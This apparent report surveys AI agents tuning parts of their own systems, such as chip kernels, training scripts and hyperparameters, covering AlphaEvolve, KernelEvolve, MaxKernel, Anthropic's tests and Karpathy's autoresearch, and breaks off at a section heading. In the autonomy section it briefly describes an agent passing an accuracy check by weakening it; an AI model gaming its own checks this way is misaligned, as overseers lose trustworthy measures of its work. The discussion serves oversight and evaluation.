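# Self-optimisation by AI agents in narrow domains, 2025 to 2030

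## What does it mean for an AI agent to optimise part of itself?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as editing a file or running a program, reads the result and chooses its next action. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that a model that answers one question and stops is not an agent. An agent can edit the code that trains or runs language models, including its own model. This allows a narrow kind of self-optimisation, in which the agent changes one part of the system it belongs to and a program scores each change.

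The claim examined here is that by 2030 agents will tune some of their own parts, in limited domains, without a person approving each change. It is more modest than the better-known claim that an AI will design its whole successor. It leaves several questions open, including which parts agents will tune and how much people will decide before the agents start.

### The parts

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Σ is the harness, the software around the model, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Under the paper's definition, an agent improves itself when signals from its own runs lead to a lasting change in θ or Σ. Notes that are discarded at the end of a task do not count. Changes to the harness are usually quick to make and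 easy to undo. Changes to the weights take longer and need more computing power, but their effects are more stable and extend across many tasks.

The pair leaves out what produces the model, such as the network's layout and the training settings. An agent that works on these mostly helps a later model, not the copy of itself doing the work. Whether that still counts as "self"-improvement depends on where one draws the boundary of the self. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws it around the whole research and development system, possibly including human researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself. The table below follows this wider usage.

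| Part | What it is | Example of a change | Rough length of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and infrastructure | Small programs that each carry out one operation on an AI chip, and the software that spreads work over many chips | Reorder a matrix multiplication so that the chip waits less for data | Seconds to minutes |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that a person or program chooses before or during training and that the model does not learn from data | Double the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights | Minutes to hours on a small model, days on a large one |
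| Architecture and learning algorithm | The layout of the neural network, and the rule that adjusts its weights | Let most layers read only the nearest 128 tokens (word fragments) of a text | Hours to days |
| Post-training | The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or specialist | Add solved mathematics problems to the training data | Hours to days |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Have the model write practice examples and train on them | Minutes to hours |
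| Harness | Prompts, memory, tools and control logic | Add an instruction to run the tests before answering | Minutes to hours |

The post-training and weights rows overlap, since post-training also changes weights. In the post-training row the agent builds a training procedure for a model, while in the weights row the model supplies the material for its own retraining.

These durations are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary with the size of the model and the number of chips. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) gives a firmer figure for architecture. The team built an open model of 7.4 billion parameters from scratch and compared the prediction error and speed of six ways of arranging attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text. They trained each candidate on 10 billion tokens with eight H100 chips. At the speeds they report, the fastest design needed about 36 hours and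 a slower one about 45.

Even this was a shortcut, since each test used roughly one four-hundredth of the about 4.2 trillion tokens used in the final model's general pre-training. Such shortcuts are hard to avoid when a full run costs too much to repeat, but whatever does best in a short test may not do best in a full run. Test length also limits how much an agent can try. On one machine, an agent can run 1,440 one-minute kernel tests a day, but fewer than five 36-hour tests a week.

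### The loop

Whatever the part, the procedure is much the same:

1. Take a working version and record its score.
2. Propose a change, usually after reading the code and the results of earlier attempts.
3. Run the changed version.
4. Score it with the evaluator, the program or test that decides what counts as better.
5. Keep the change if the score has risen by more than a set margin. Otherwise restore the previous version.
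6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The agent replaces the current version, x, with a changed version, x′, when s(x′) > s(x) + δ, where s is the evaluator and δ is the margin. Two runs of the same program rarely give exactly the same result, so without the margin the agent would keep changes that scored higher only by chance.

The procedure is older than language-model agents. Neural architecture search, which automates the design of network layouts, used it in the 2010s. Language-model agents propose better changes. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through huge spaces of low-level code or raw weights, and Ren and colleagues argue that natural language reduces the number of changes worth considering.

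Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again, while the goal and the measure of success stay as people set them.

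A timer and a set of correctness checks make a comparatively good evaluator, but many loops have only weaker signals. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists the signals that guide such loops: unit tests (small checks that a piece of code behaves as it should), outcomes in an environment, reference answers, the system's own judgement, and learned scorers such as a second language model acting as a judge. Chen, Wang and Qu rank signals by how well they can verify a result, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher. This is one reason to expect progress on kernels to differ from progress on, say, prompts for open-ended writing.

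In a simple example with invented numbers, an agent receives a script that trains a small model in 10.0 minutes. It may try five changes, and it keeps a change only if the trained model passes an accuracy check and training time falls by at least 0.2 minutes.

| Round | Proposed change | Minutes | Accuracy check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the learning rate | 9.4 | Pass | Keep |
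| 2 | Process more examples at once | 9.3 | Pass | Discard (gain below the margin) |
| 3 | Load the next data while the chip is still busy | 8.7 | Pass | Keep |
| 4 | Store each number with fewer digits | 7.1 | Fail | Discard |
| 5 | Merge two operations into one kernel | 8.3 | Pass | Keep |

By its own timings, the agent has cut training time by 17%, and nobody approved any of the five changes it tried. If a person now reruns the final script several times and finds an average of 8.6 minutes, the real saving is 14%. The agent's figure was too high because the loop tends to keep versions that happened to run quickly when it timed them. The five trials took 42.8 minutes of machine time, so the search saves time overall only after 31 further training runs.

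### Improving a system, improving oneself, and recursion

The agent in this example has improved one of its own parts, in the wider sense above, if the script trains the next version of the language model inside the agent. If the script trains a weather-forecasting model instead, the agent has improved another system and is itself unchanged. The work may be identical in both cases, and reports of AI speeding up AI often don't distinguish between them.

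Recursive self-improvement also requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this criterion to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished getting better at improving from getting better at tasks. A script that trains a model 14% faster does not meet the criterion by itself. It might contribute indirectly, since faster training allows more experiments, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a change to one component does not necessarily raise a system's general research ability.

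What Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test checks directly whether the new agent is a better improver than the old one. It gives both agents the same starting script and the same budget, then compares what they produce. If the old agent gets from 10.0 minutes to 8.6 and the new one gets to 7.9 (invented numbers again), the new agent is the better improver, at least on that script. Among the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 started both versions from the same point with matched budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also note that many useful systems never change the procedure that proposes improvements. An agent could therefore fulfil the claim about 2030 without any recursion.

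The recursive idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better successors and so set off an "intelligence explosion". As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, his argument concerned feedback in technological development and does not depend on one program rewriting its own code. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, did edit its own problem-solving rules, though according to Ren and colleagues it depended heavily on its user to remove the unproductive ones. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a theoretical design that needs no such user. The machine searches for possible rewrites of its code, and makes one only after proving that doing so now yields a higher expected sum of future rewards than leaving the code alone, including the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The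 rewrite may replace any part of the program, even the part that searches for proofs. The design's main limitation is that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. Such a proof is infeasible in practice for a new prompt or learning rate. Later researchers therefore replaced proof with testing, which guarantees nothing beyond the cases tested. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions according to their scores on programming tasks.

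### Degrees of autonomy

Before a loop starts, people usually set the goal, the evaluator, the budget and the edits the agent may make. In the invented example, they asked for shorter training time, supplied the timer and the accuracy check, allowed five rounds and opened the training script for editing. They would have been wise to keep the accuracy check closed to edits, because an agent that can edit the check can pass it by weakening it. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish bounded self-refinement, which has a fixed evaluator outside the system, from open-ended self-refinement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement.

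These decisions leave room for a lot of independent work. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieved alone and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which could not be seen from the score within the experiment.

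Calling these agents simply autonomous would be misleading, and so would denying that they were autonomous. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates autonomy (who selects and carries out the revisions) from effectiveness (what the revisions achieve). An agent may have complete freedom and accomplish very little, or be tightly confined and still do excellent work on a single kernel.

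Researchers have proposed several scales for autonomy. The one from Chen, Wang and Qu has three levels, based on who validates a change. At the first level, a person reviews every change. At the second, called human-on-the-loop, a program scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the third, the system generates, validates and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey fall under the second level. So does the claim about 2030, since it rules out human approval of each change but allows people to inspect the result.

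Another scale is based on who decides what to try. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports on a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. In the first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later determines what new information it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the improvement methods. The researchers expect software engineering to move through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, but give no timetable.

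Anthropic has tried to measure AI's role in its research and development, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from its Slack messages and other internal records. They cover research and development in general, so they do not show how often Claude was tuning a part of Claude. They still help to place the claim about 2030, because tuning a named part against a test that people chose requires considerably less autonomy than AL5, where an agent would find the problem, decide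 what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

A single figure for a whole company also hides differences between parts. Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1 rated how independently agents had worked on the project. They gave higher ratings to running experiments, monitoring and deployment than to designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement. The sample is small and the contributors had a stake in the project, but their ratings suggest that the answer for 2030 will differ from one row of the table to the next.

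## Can agents speed up the code and chips they run on?

Google and Meta already use code that agents wrote for their chips and data centres. Much of it is kernels, the small programs that run on AI chips. The goal is usually clear, since a new kernel should produce the same output as the old one in less time. This makes kernels an easier case for self-optimisation than most other parts of an AI system.

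### Why kernels suit automation

Training or running a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A chip can do the same multiplication in different orders and keep the numbers in different places as it works. These choices affect speed because a chip has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. A kernel therefore cuts each matrix into tiles, loads a few tiles into fast memory, multiplies them and moves on to the next few.

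Tile size is a typical thing to optimise. To multiply two n × n matrices with square tiles of side b, the chip reads about 2n³/b numbers from slow memory, so doubling b halves the reading. But fast memory has to hold about three tiles at once, or 3b² numbers, which limits b. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, chooses a reasonable size automatically, and specialists can often improve on it by hand.

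An agent can test a new kernel without training a model. It runs the new kernel and a trusted version on the same inputs and, if the outputs match, times the new one. If the agent times it on the production chip, with matrices of the production size, the speedup should be roughly the same in production. A network design that does better in short training runs may not do better in full-length ones.

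Matching outputs still don't prove that a kernel is correct. Because chips round numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so the evaluator has to tolerate small differences. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a kernel-writing system at Google, uses a relative tolerance of 1% for most of its 50 tasks and 10% for three. A looser tolerance lets more kernels through, possibly including some whose errors would matter over a long training run.

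There are many kernels to write. *KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team, 2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one type of chip. Meta uses chips from NVIDIA and AMD as well as its own, and new generations arrive every 12 to 18 months and make old optimisations obsolete.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It is not limited to kernels, and can work on any program that another program can score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure:

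1. People write the evaluator, which can return more than one score. For a kernel, it would check the output and return the speed.
2. People supply a seed program and mark the blocks of code that the system may change. The seed has to run, but it can be very crude.
3. The system picks a parent program from its archive, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
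4. A language model proposes edits. Each edit gives the exact lines to find and the lines to put in their place.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests and reserve the harder ones for programs that do well.
6. The system stores the program and its scores in the archive, then picks another parent.

The 2025 version used two models to suggest edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. The code outside the marked blocks never changes, and this includes the evaluator, according to Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*.

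AlphaEvolve's archive is the main difference between it and a loop that keeps only the best version so far. Such a loop discards every change that makes a program slower, even if one more change would have made it the fastest version yet. AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs, using two older ideas from evolutionary computing. One, MAP-Elites, groups programs by traits and keeps good examples from each group. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), these traits may include length and complexity. The other idea is to let several populations develop separately, as if on islands. Variety helps when an improvement takes many steps. One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results needed 15 successive changes to the starting program, including a new loss function (the measure of error that the program tries to reduce).

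AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer attempts than its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch used millions of samples from a small language model, and each candidate had to be tested within 20 minutes on one CPU. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. This allows it to work on problems where tests take longer than timing a kernel, such as those that require training a small model. In their comparisons, AlphaEvolve performed better with better language models.

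It is debatable whether AlphaEvolve counts as an agent. Davis (2025) says in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that it is no more an agent than a desk calculator. AlphaEvolve does run a language model in a loop with an evaluator, and later proposals build on earlier results. But a fixed program decides which earlier attempts the model sees, so the model has less control over the work than a coding agent that opens files and chooses its own experiments.

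People do a lot of work before the loop starts. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves the customer to design the evaluator, because what counts as a good result differs so much between uses. In mathematics this can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. An engineer who wants a faster kernel has an advantage, because the existing kernel already defines the correct output.

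### Results inside Google

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces (tiles). This made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the 23% as an average and adds that AlphaEvolve received no description of the hardware. It worked from measured running times alone and still beat the rule that human experts had designed for choosing tile sizes.

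This is self-optimisation in the wide sense, because Gemini is the model inside AlphaEvolve and its later versions cost less to train.

Journalists focused more on a different result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The gain in Gemini's training did not come from this method. Davis doubts that it has much practical value, because it relies on complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications. He calculates that the method would need between 50 and 144 multiplications for the ordinary numbers used in most applications.

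AlphaEvolve also wrote a new scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule estimates how well each job fits each machine. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule targets stranded resources, such as processors that sit idle because their machine has run out of memory. Google DeepMind says that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and that by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. The rule is short enough for engineers to read and debug.

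In chip design, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It wrote the change in Verilog, a language that chip designers use to describe circuits. TPU designers confirmed that the smaller circuit still gave correct results before adding it to an upcoming chip. This check matters more than it does for a kernel, because nobody can restore the previous circuit once the chip is made. The benefit also takes longer to arrive, because Google must first build the chips and put them to work.

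AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

All these figures come from Google, and outsiders have had few ways to check them. Davis found the practical results impressive but wrote in June 2025 that Google had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. He asked how much human time and computing the successes had required, and how many attempts had failed. The answers matter for judging both the system's value and its autonomy. If engineers had to adjust the evaluator twenty times before a search succeeded, the system was less autonomous than if the search had succeeded at the first attempt, even if the resulting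 kernel was the same.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in the design of the next generation of TPUs. It says that Google has built a counterintuitive but efficient circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into the silicon of those chips, which may be the change it had announced the year before. The same update lists several improvements to other software:

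- AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small store for quick access. This took two days, compared with months of intensive work by people in the past.
- In Spanner, one of Google's databases, a new rule for reorganising stored data cut write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data that the system physically writes for each unit that a user asks it to store.
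- Insights from AlphaEvolve led to new compiler strategies that cut the storage space of software by nearly 9%.

Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger used it to train and run some of its chemistry models about four times as fast. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to an article by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

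This is good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory and on more than one kind of code. Much of it is not evidence of self-optimisation, though, because Gemini gains nothing directly from a faster database or a better model at Klarna. The 2026 update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction reported in 2025 remains the most direct measure of what AlphaEvolve has done for the model it runs on.

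### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A 23% gain on a kernel shrank to 1% for the whole run because the kernel accounts for only a small part of the training time. Suppose that a kernel takes a share f of the total and an agent makes it k times as fast. It then takes f/k of the old total, so the saving on the whole run is

f − f/k = f × (1 − 1/k).

The Gemini kernel's speedup of k = 1.23 cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. If that saves 1% of the whole training run, the kernel originally took up f = 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of the run. Optimising this kernel can therefore save at most 5.3% of the original training time, and AlphaEvolve has already saved 1 percentage point of that.

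Both of Google's figures are rounded, so the estimate is rough. If the true saving on the run is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of the run is between about 3% and 8%. The table shows how the saving would grow if the kernel became faster still, and gives the same figures for a hypothetical kernel that takes up half the run.

| Speed of the kernel | Saving if it takes 5.3% of the run | Saving if it takes 50% of the run |
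|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% | 45% |
| Takes no time at all | 5.3% | 50% |

The general rule, Amdahl's law, implies that each further gain on the same kernel saves less time, and that an agent should move on to whatever now takes the most time. To halve the training time, agents would have to speed up parts that together make up more than half of it. These would include many kernels, and probably also communication between chips and data loading.

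On a large training run that would have taken 100 days, a 1% saving frees the entire cluster for a day. Google only has to do the search once and can use the result in every later run that relies on the same kernel, until a new chip or network design makes it obsolete.

The law also applies to people's work. As Claude writes more of the code at Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck, and the company expects similar limits elsewhere. A kernel agent that cuts weeks of work to hours may therefore produce kernels faster than engineers can review them.

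### What the agent has to beat

Some later systems report much larger gains than 23%. But these speed-ups are relative to the code that the agent starts from or competes with, so their size depends on how good that code is.

The field's common benchmark, KernelBench, contains 250 problems in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The easiest problems involve single operations. The middle level asks for several operations in one kernel, which saves trips to slow memory, and the hardest level consists of complete networks. Meta's KernelEvolve passed all 250 and also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three types of chip. Passing shows that the kernels give the right outputs but gives little indication of their speed.

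KernelEvolve searches a branching tree of attempts. It scores each kernel as

score = time of the compiled PyTorch version / time of the new kernel,

and gives zero to any kernel that fails to run or gives wrong results. Before each attempt, the system looks up relevant notes on the chip and on earlier failures and adds them to the prompt. Without this, language models would struggle to write for Meta's own chips, since their training data contains little or nothing about them.

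In production, the reported speedups over PyTorch range from 1.25 times for a search operation to 17 times for one step in training on a Meta chip. PyTorch has to serve many kinds of model and chip, so a kernel written for one case should be able to beat it. KernelEvolve claims only competitive performance against kernels written by experts. The saving in labour may matter more, as development time fell from weeks to hours.

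For some of these kernels, having a working version matters more than making it fast. Meta's advertising models prepare their input with more than 200 different operations. If even one lacks a kernel for the new chip, engineers may have to run the preparation on separate machines. In one production model, 99% of requests finished within 61 milliseconds with a single connection to the accelerator, and within 97 milliseconds with an extra tier of machines in between.

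KernelEvolve runs continuously and writes kernels for hundreds of Meta's models, making it one of the clearest cases of an agent optimising production code on a large scale. Most of those models choose advertisements and other content, so the agent is mostly improving systems other than itself. Meta's language model Llama is a partial exception, because KernelEvolve can use Llama to write kernels and has made one of the model's attention kernels 4.6 times as fast.

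MaxKernel allows a better comparison with human experts. Wang and colleagues tested it on *JAXBench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks for Google's TPUs, of which 33 come from KernelBench and 17 from well-known AI models. Eight of those 17 include a kernel that specialists optimised by hand, which can be compared with MaxKernel's. MaxKernel divides the work among several agents, which plan a kernel, write it, test it, adjust settings such as tile size, and measure where the chip loses time, then use these measurements to plan the next version. The tests stay fixed from the start.

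Without this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct kernel for only 10 of the 50 tasks, even with 100 independent attempts at each. With five rounds of testing and revision, a typical run solved 48. Five such runs in parallel solved all 50, and the fastest kernels were on average 1.62 times as fast as code from Google's standard compiler. *JAXBench* found that simply adding selected technical documentation to the prompt also raised the share of correct attempts, from 5.8% to 37.3%.

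The average includes many tasks with no gain. To show how gains are spread, Wang and colleagues use a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the agent's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. For the parallel runs, fast_p was 68% (34 of 50 tasks) at p = 1 and 24% at p = 2. The agent failed to beat the compiler on 16 tasks, and the average counts each of these as a speedup of 1.0 even if the new kernel was slower.

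Wang and colleagues report that, on the eight tasks with a hand-optimised kernel, MaxKernel's kernels were on average 2.32 times as fast as the compiled code, while the experts' kernels were 2.02 times as fast. The paper's individual results give different averages, 2.69 for the agent and 2.43 for the experts. By either set of figures, the agent's kernels were between 10% and 15% faster than the experts'.

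Even that lead depends on one task, paged attention, which stores the model's working memory of a text in separate blocks. The agent reached 6.74 times the compiler's speed on it, and the experts reached 2.41 times. Over the other seven tasks, the agent averaged 2.36 times and the experts 2.43. On a related task, ragged paged attention, the experts reached 4.65 times and the agent 1.42. The agent seems roughly equal to specialists on this small sample, with large differences from kernel to kernel.

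The same paper shows how much the baseline matters. In the table below, an "ordinary" baseline is code that leaves the details to the compiler.

| Operation | Baseline | MaxKernel's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention in DeepSeek-V4, while reading a prompt | Ordinary | 7.85 times |
| A training step for one type of layer in Qwen3-Next | Ordinary | 4.70 times |
| The core operation of Mamba-2 | Ordinary | 1.10 times |
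| Multi-head latent attention | Hand-written kernel | 1.09 times |
| Plain matrix multiplication | Ordinary | 1.03 times |

The largest gains are on new and unusual operations, where the compiler does badly. Gains are small on plain matrix multiplication, which engineers have worked on for decades. The experts' kernel for this task was also only 1.03 times as fast as the compiler's, so an agent can match the best human work and still gain almost nothing over the compiler.

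MaxKernel can run without supervision, but it also has a mode that stops after each phase so an engineer can inspect the plan or correct the code. Wang and colleagues recommend this mode for complex kernels. In the automatic mode, people still choose the kernel, the hardware and the tolerance.

### Anthropic's training-code test

The largest speedup comes from Anthropic's test of how much faster each new Claude model can make a training script. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the script about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

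Anthropic describes the starting point only as code that trains a small AI model. Claude's version runs 52 times as fast, so it takes less than 2% of the original time. By Amdahl's law, Claude must have sped up or removed parts that made up at least 98% of the running time, so almost none of the original script can have been close to its maximum speed. The human figure also suggests this, since a researcher could hardly make well-tuned code 4 times as fast in a working day.

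Production code leaves much less room for improvement. Specialists have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code behind a large training run, and much of the remaining time goes on operations such as matrix multiplication, where the compiler alone does nearly as well as experts. A large run also needs time for steps that a small one may not need, such as exchanging results between thousands of chips. Anthropic itself warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training.

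The company considers the comparison between models more informative, because every model gets the same task. The rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that Claude has become better at this kind of work, but it does not mean that Claude became seventeen times as good. Speed-ups multiply, so two independent changes that each make the code about 7 times as fast would reach 52. A model that finds one more such change than its predecessor will therefore score about 7 times as high.

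The comparison with people also needs care, because the human estimate is the time needed to reach a fourfold speedup, not the best result a person could achieve in a week or a month. To learn what agents could save in practice, researchers would have to start from the code a company already uses for its largest models and measure the time saved on a complete run. Google's 1% is a result of that kind, though it dates from 2025 and comes from a single kernel.

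## Can agents tune hyperparameters and training settings?

A new learning rate changes what a model learns, whereas a faster kernel leaves the model's calculations almost unchanged. The only sure way to find out whether a new learning rate helps is to train a model with it, which takes minutes at least. Ordinary software has done this kind of tuning since long before language-model agents existed, so an agent adds something only if it does better than both that software and people.

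### Tuning without a language model

Random search is the simplest method. A person lists the settings and gives a range for each. The program draws random combinations from those ranges, trains a model with each one and keeps the best. This usually works better than a regular grid, because often only a few settings matter much. In nine trials, a 3 × 3 grid tests only three learning rates, while random search tests nine.

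Random search learns nothing from its own results. Bayesian optimisation does, by fitting a statistical model to the trials so far. For any combination of settings x, this model predicts the loss, or error, and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the combination with the highest expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f* − f(x))]

Here f* is the lowest loss so far, f(x) is the unknown loss at x, and E means the average over all the values that f(x) might take. In words, the formula asks by how much x should beat the current best on average, if every failure counts as zero. Failures count as zero because the program can always go back to the old settings. If the prediction is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

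EI(x) = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f* − μ)/σ.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 3.30. The model predicts 3.29 for settings A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 3.31 for settings B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvement is 0.011 for A and 0.015 for B. The program tries B next, even though B's predicted loss is higher than the current best, because B has a fair chance of a much lower loss.

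Successive halving saves time in another way, by stopping poor trials early. It trains many candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest and repeats. With 16 candidates and a full training time of 80 minutes, the budget works out as follows:

| Round | Candidates | Minutes for each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
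| 4 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

The search takes 400 minutes, even if every round starts training from scratch. Training all 16 candidates in full would take 1,280 minutes. A candidate that starts slowly may still finish well, as often happens with a low learning rate, but the program will have dropped it after five minutes.

All these methods need a person to decide which settings the program may vary and over what range. A range that is too narrow may exclude the best value, while one that is too wide wastes trials. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted a list of 14 settings automatically from a training script, but still had to choose the ranges by hand, such as 4 to 24 layers. Within their ranges, 56% of random trials crashed because the chip ran out of memory.

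### What autoresearch adds

An agent that edits code can change parts of the training setup that nobody listed in advance. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, demonstrated this in March 2026 with a small system called autoresearch. It lets a coding agent edit one file of about 630 lines, which contains the whole model, the learning algorithm and the training loop. A second file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data and calculates the score. A third file contains Karpathy's instructions in plain English.

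Each training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A lower score is better. The measure does not depend on how the model divides text into tokens, so the agent can compare very different designs. According to Data Science Dojo, the agent saves each version that improves the score and otherwise restores the previous one.

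According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), an agent ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and they still helped.

He measured this with nanochat, his open project for training small chatbots. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. The agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The new run also used about 8% less text per model parameter, so most of the saving seems to have come from learning more from each piece of text, and only a little from processing it faster.

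Some of the changes were repairs. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a group of weights that lacked regularisation, which discourages weights from growing too large. A classical tuner could have found a good value for either if someone had listed it as a setting to tune, but neither was originally in the code. According to the software company Apidog, a later round of autoresearch brought the leaderboard time down to 1.65 hours.

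Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning. He replied that AutoML's search for network designs was useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. His agent uses the same kind of loop as AutoML but can make a much wider range of changes.

### What the demonstration controlled

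The before-and-after comparison was fairly careful. Both runs used the same text collection and launch command, apart from the amount of text. Karpathy ran the new version five times to allow for variation between runs. Its average CORE score was 0.269, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565. He did not shorten the training further because the model's error on unseen text was only just lower than in the previous record. The final check also differed from the agent's own test by using a larger model and the CORE score.

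Nobody gave a classical tuner or a skilled person the same starting code and 700 trials, so we don't know how much of the 11% required a language model. The demonstration was also a single search, and the leaderboard does not separate the effects of the 20 changes. Karpathy used a private version of autoresearch that may have differed from the public one. One chip can complete only 576 five-minute runs in two days, so some of the 700 trials either ran in parallel or were shorter.

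People had already made the largest recent gain. In the month before the agent's record, training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because Karpathy switched to a different text dataset that another contributor had found. The agent could not have made this change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data lie outside the file it may edit.

Kahn also points out that the agent tuned a much smaller model than the one it ran on, so it was not refining its own training. Autoresearch was therefore a test of the method, not yet a case of self-optimisation.

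### Agents against classical tuners

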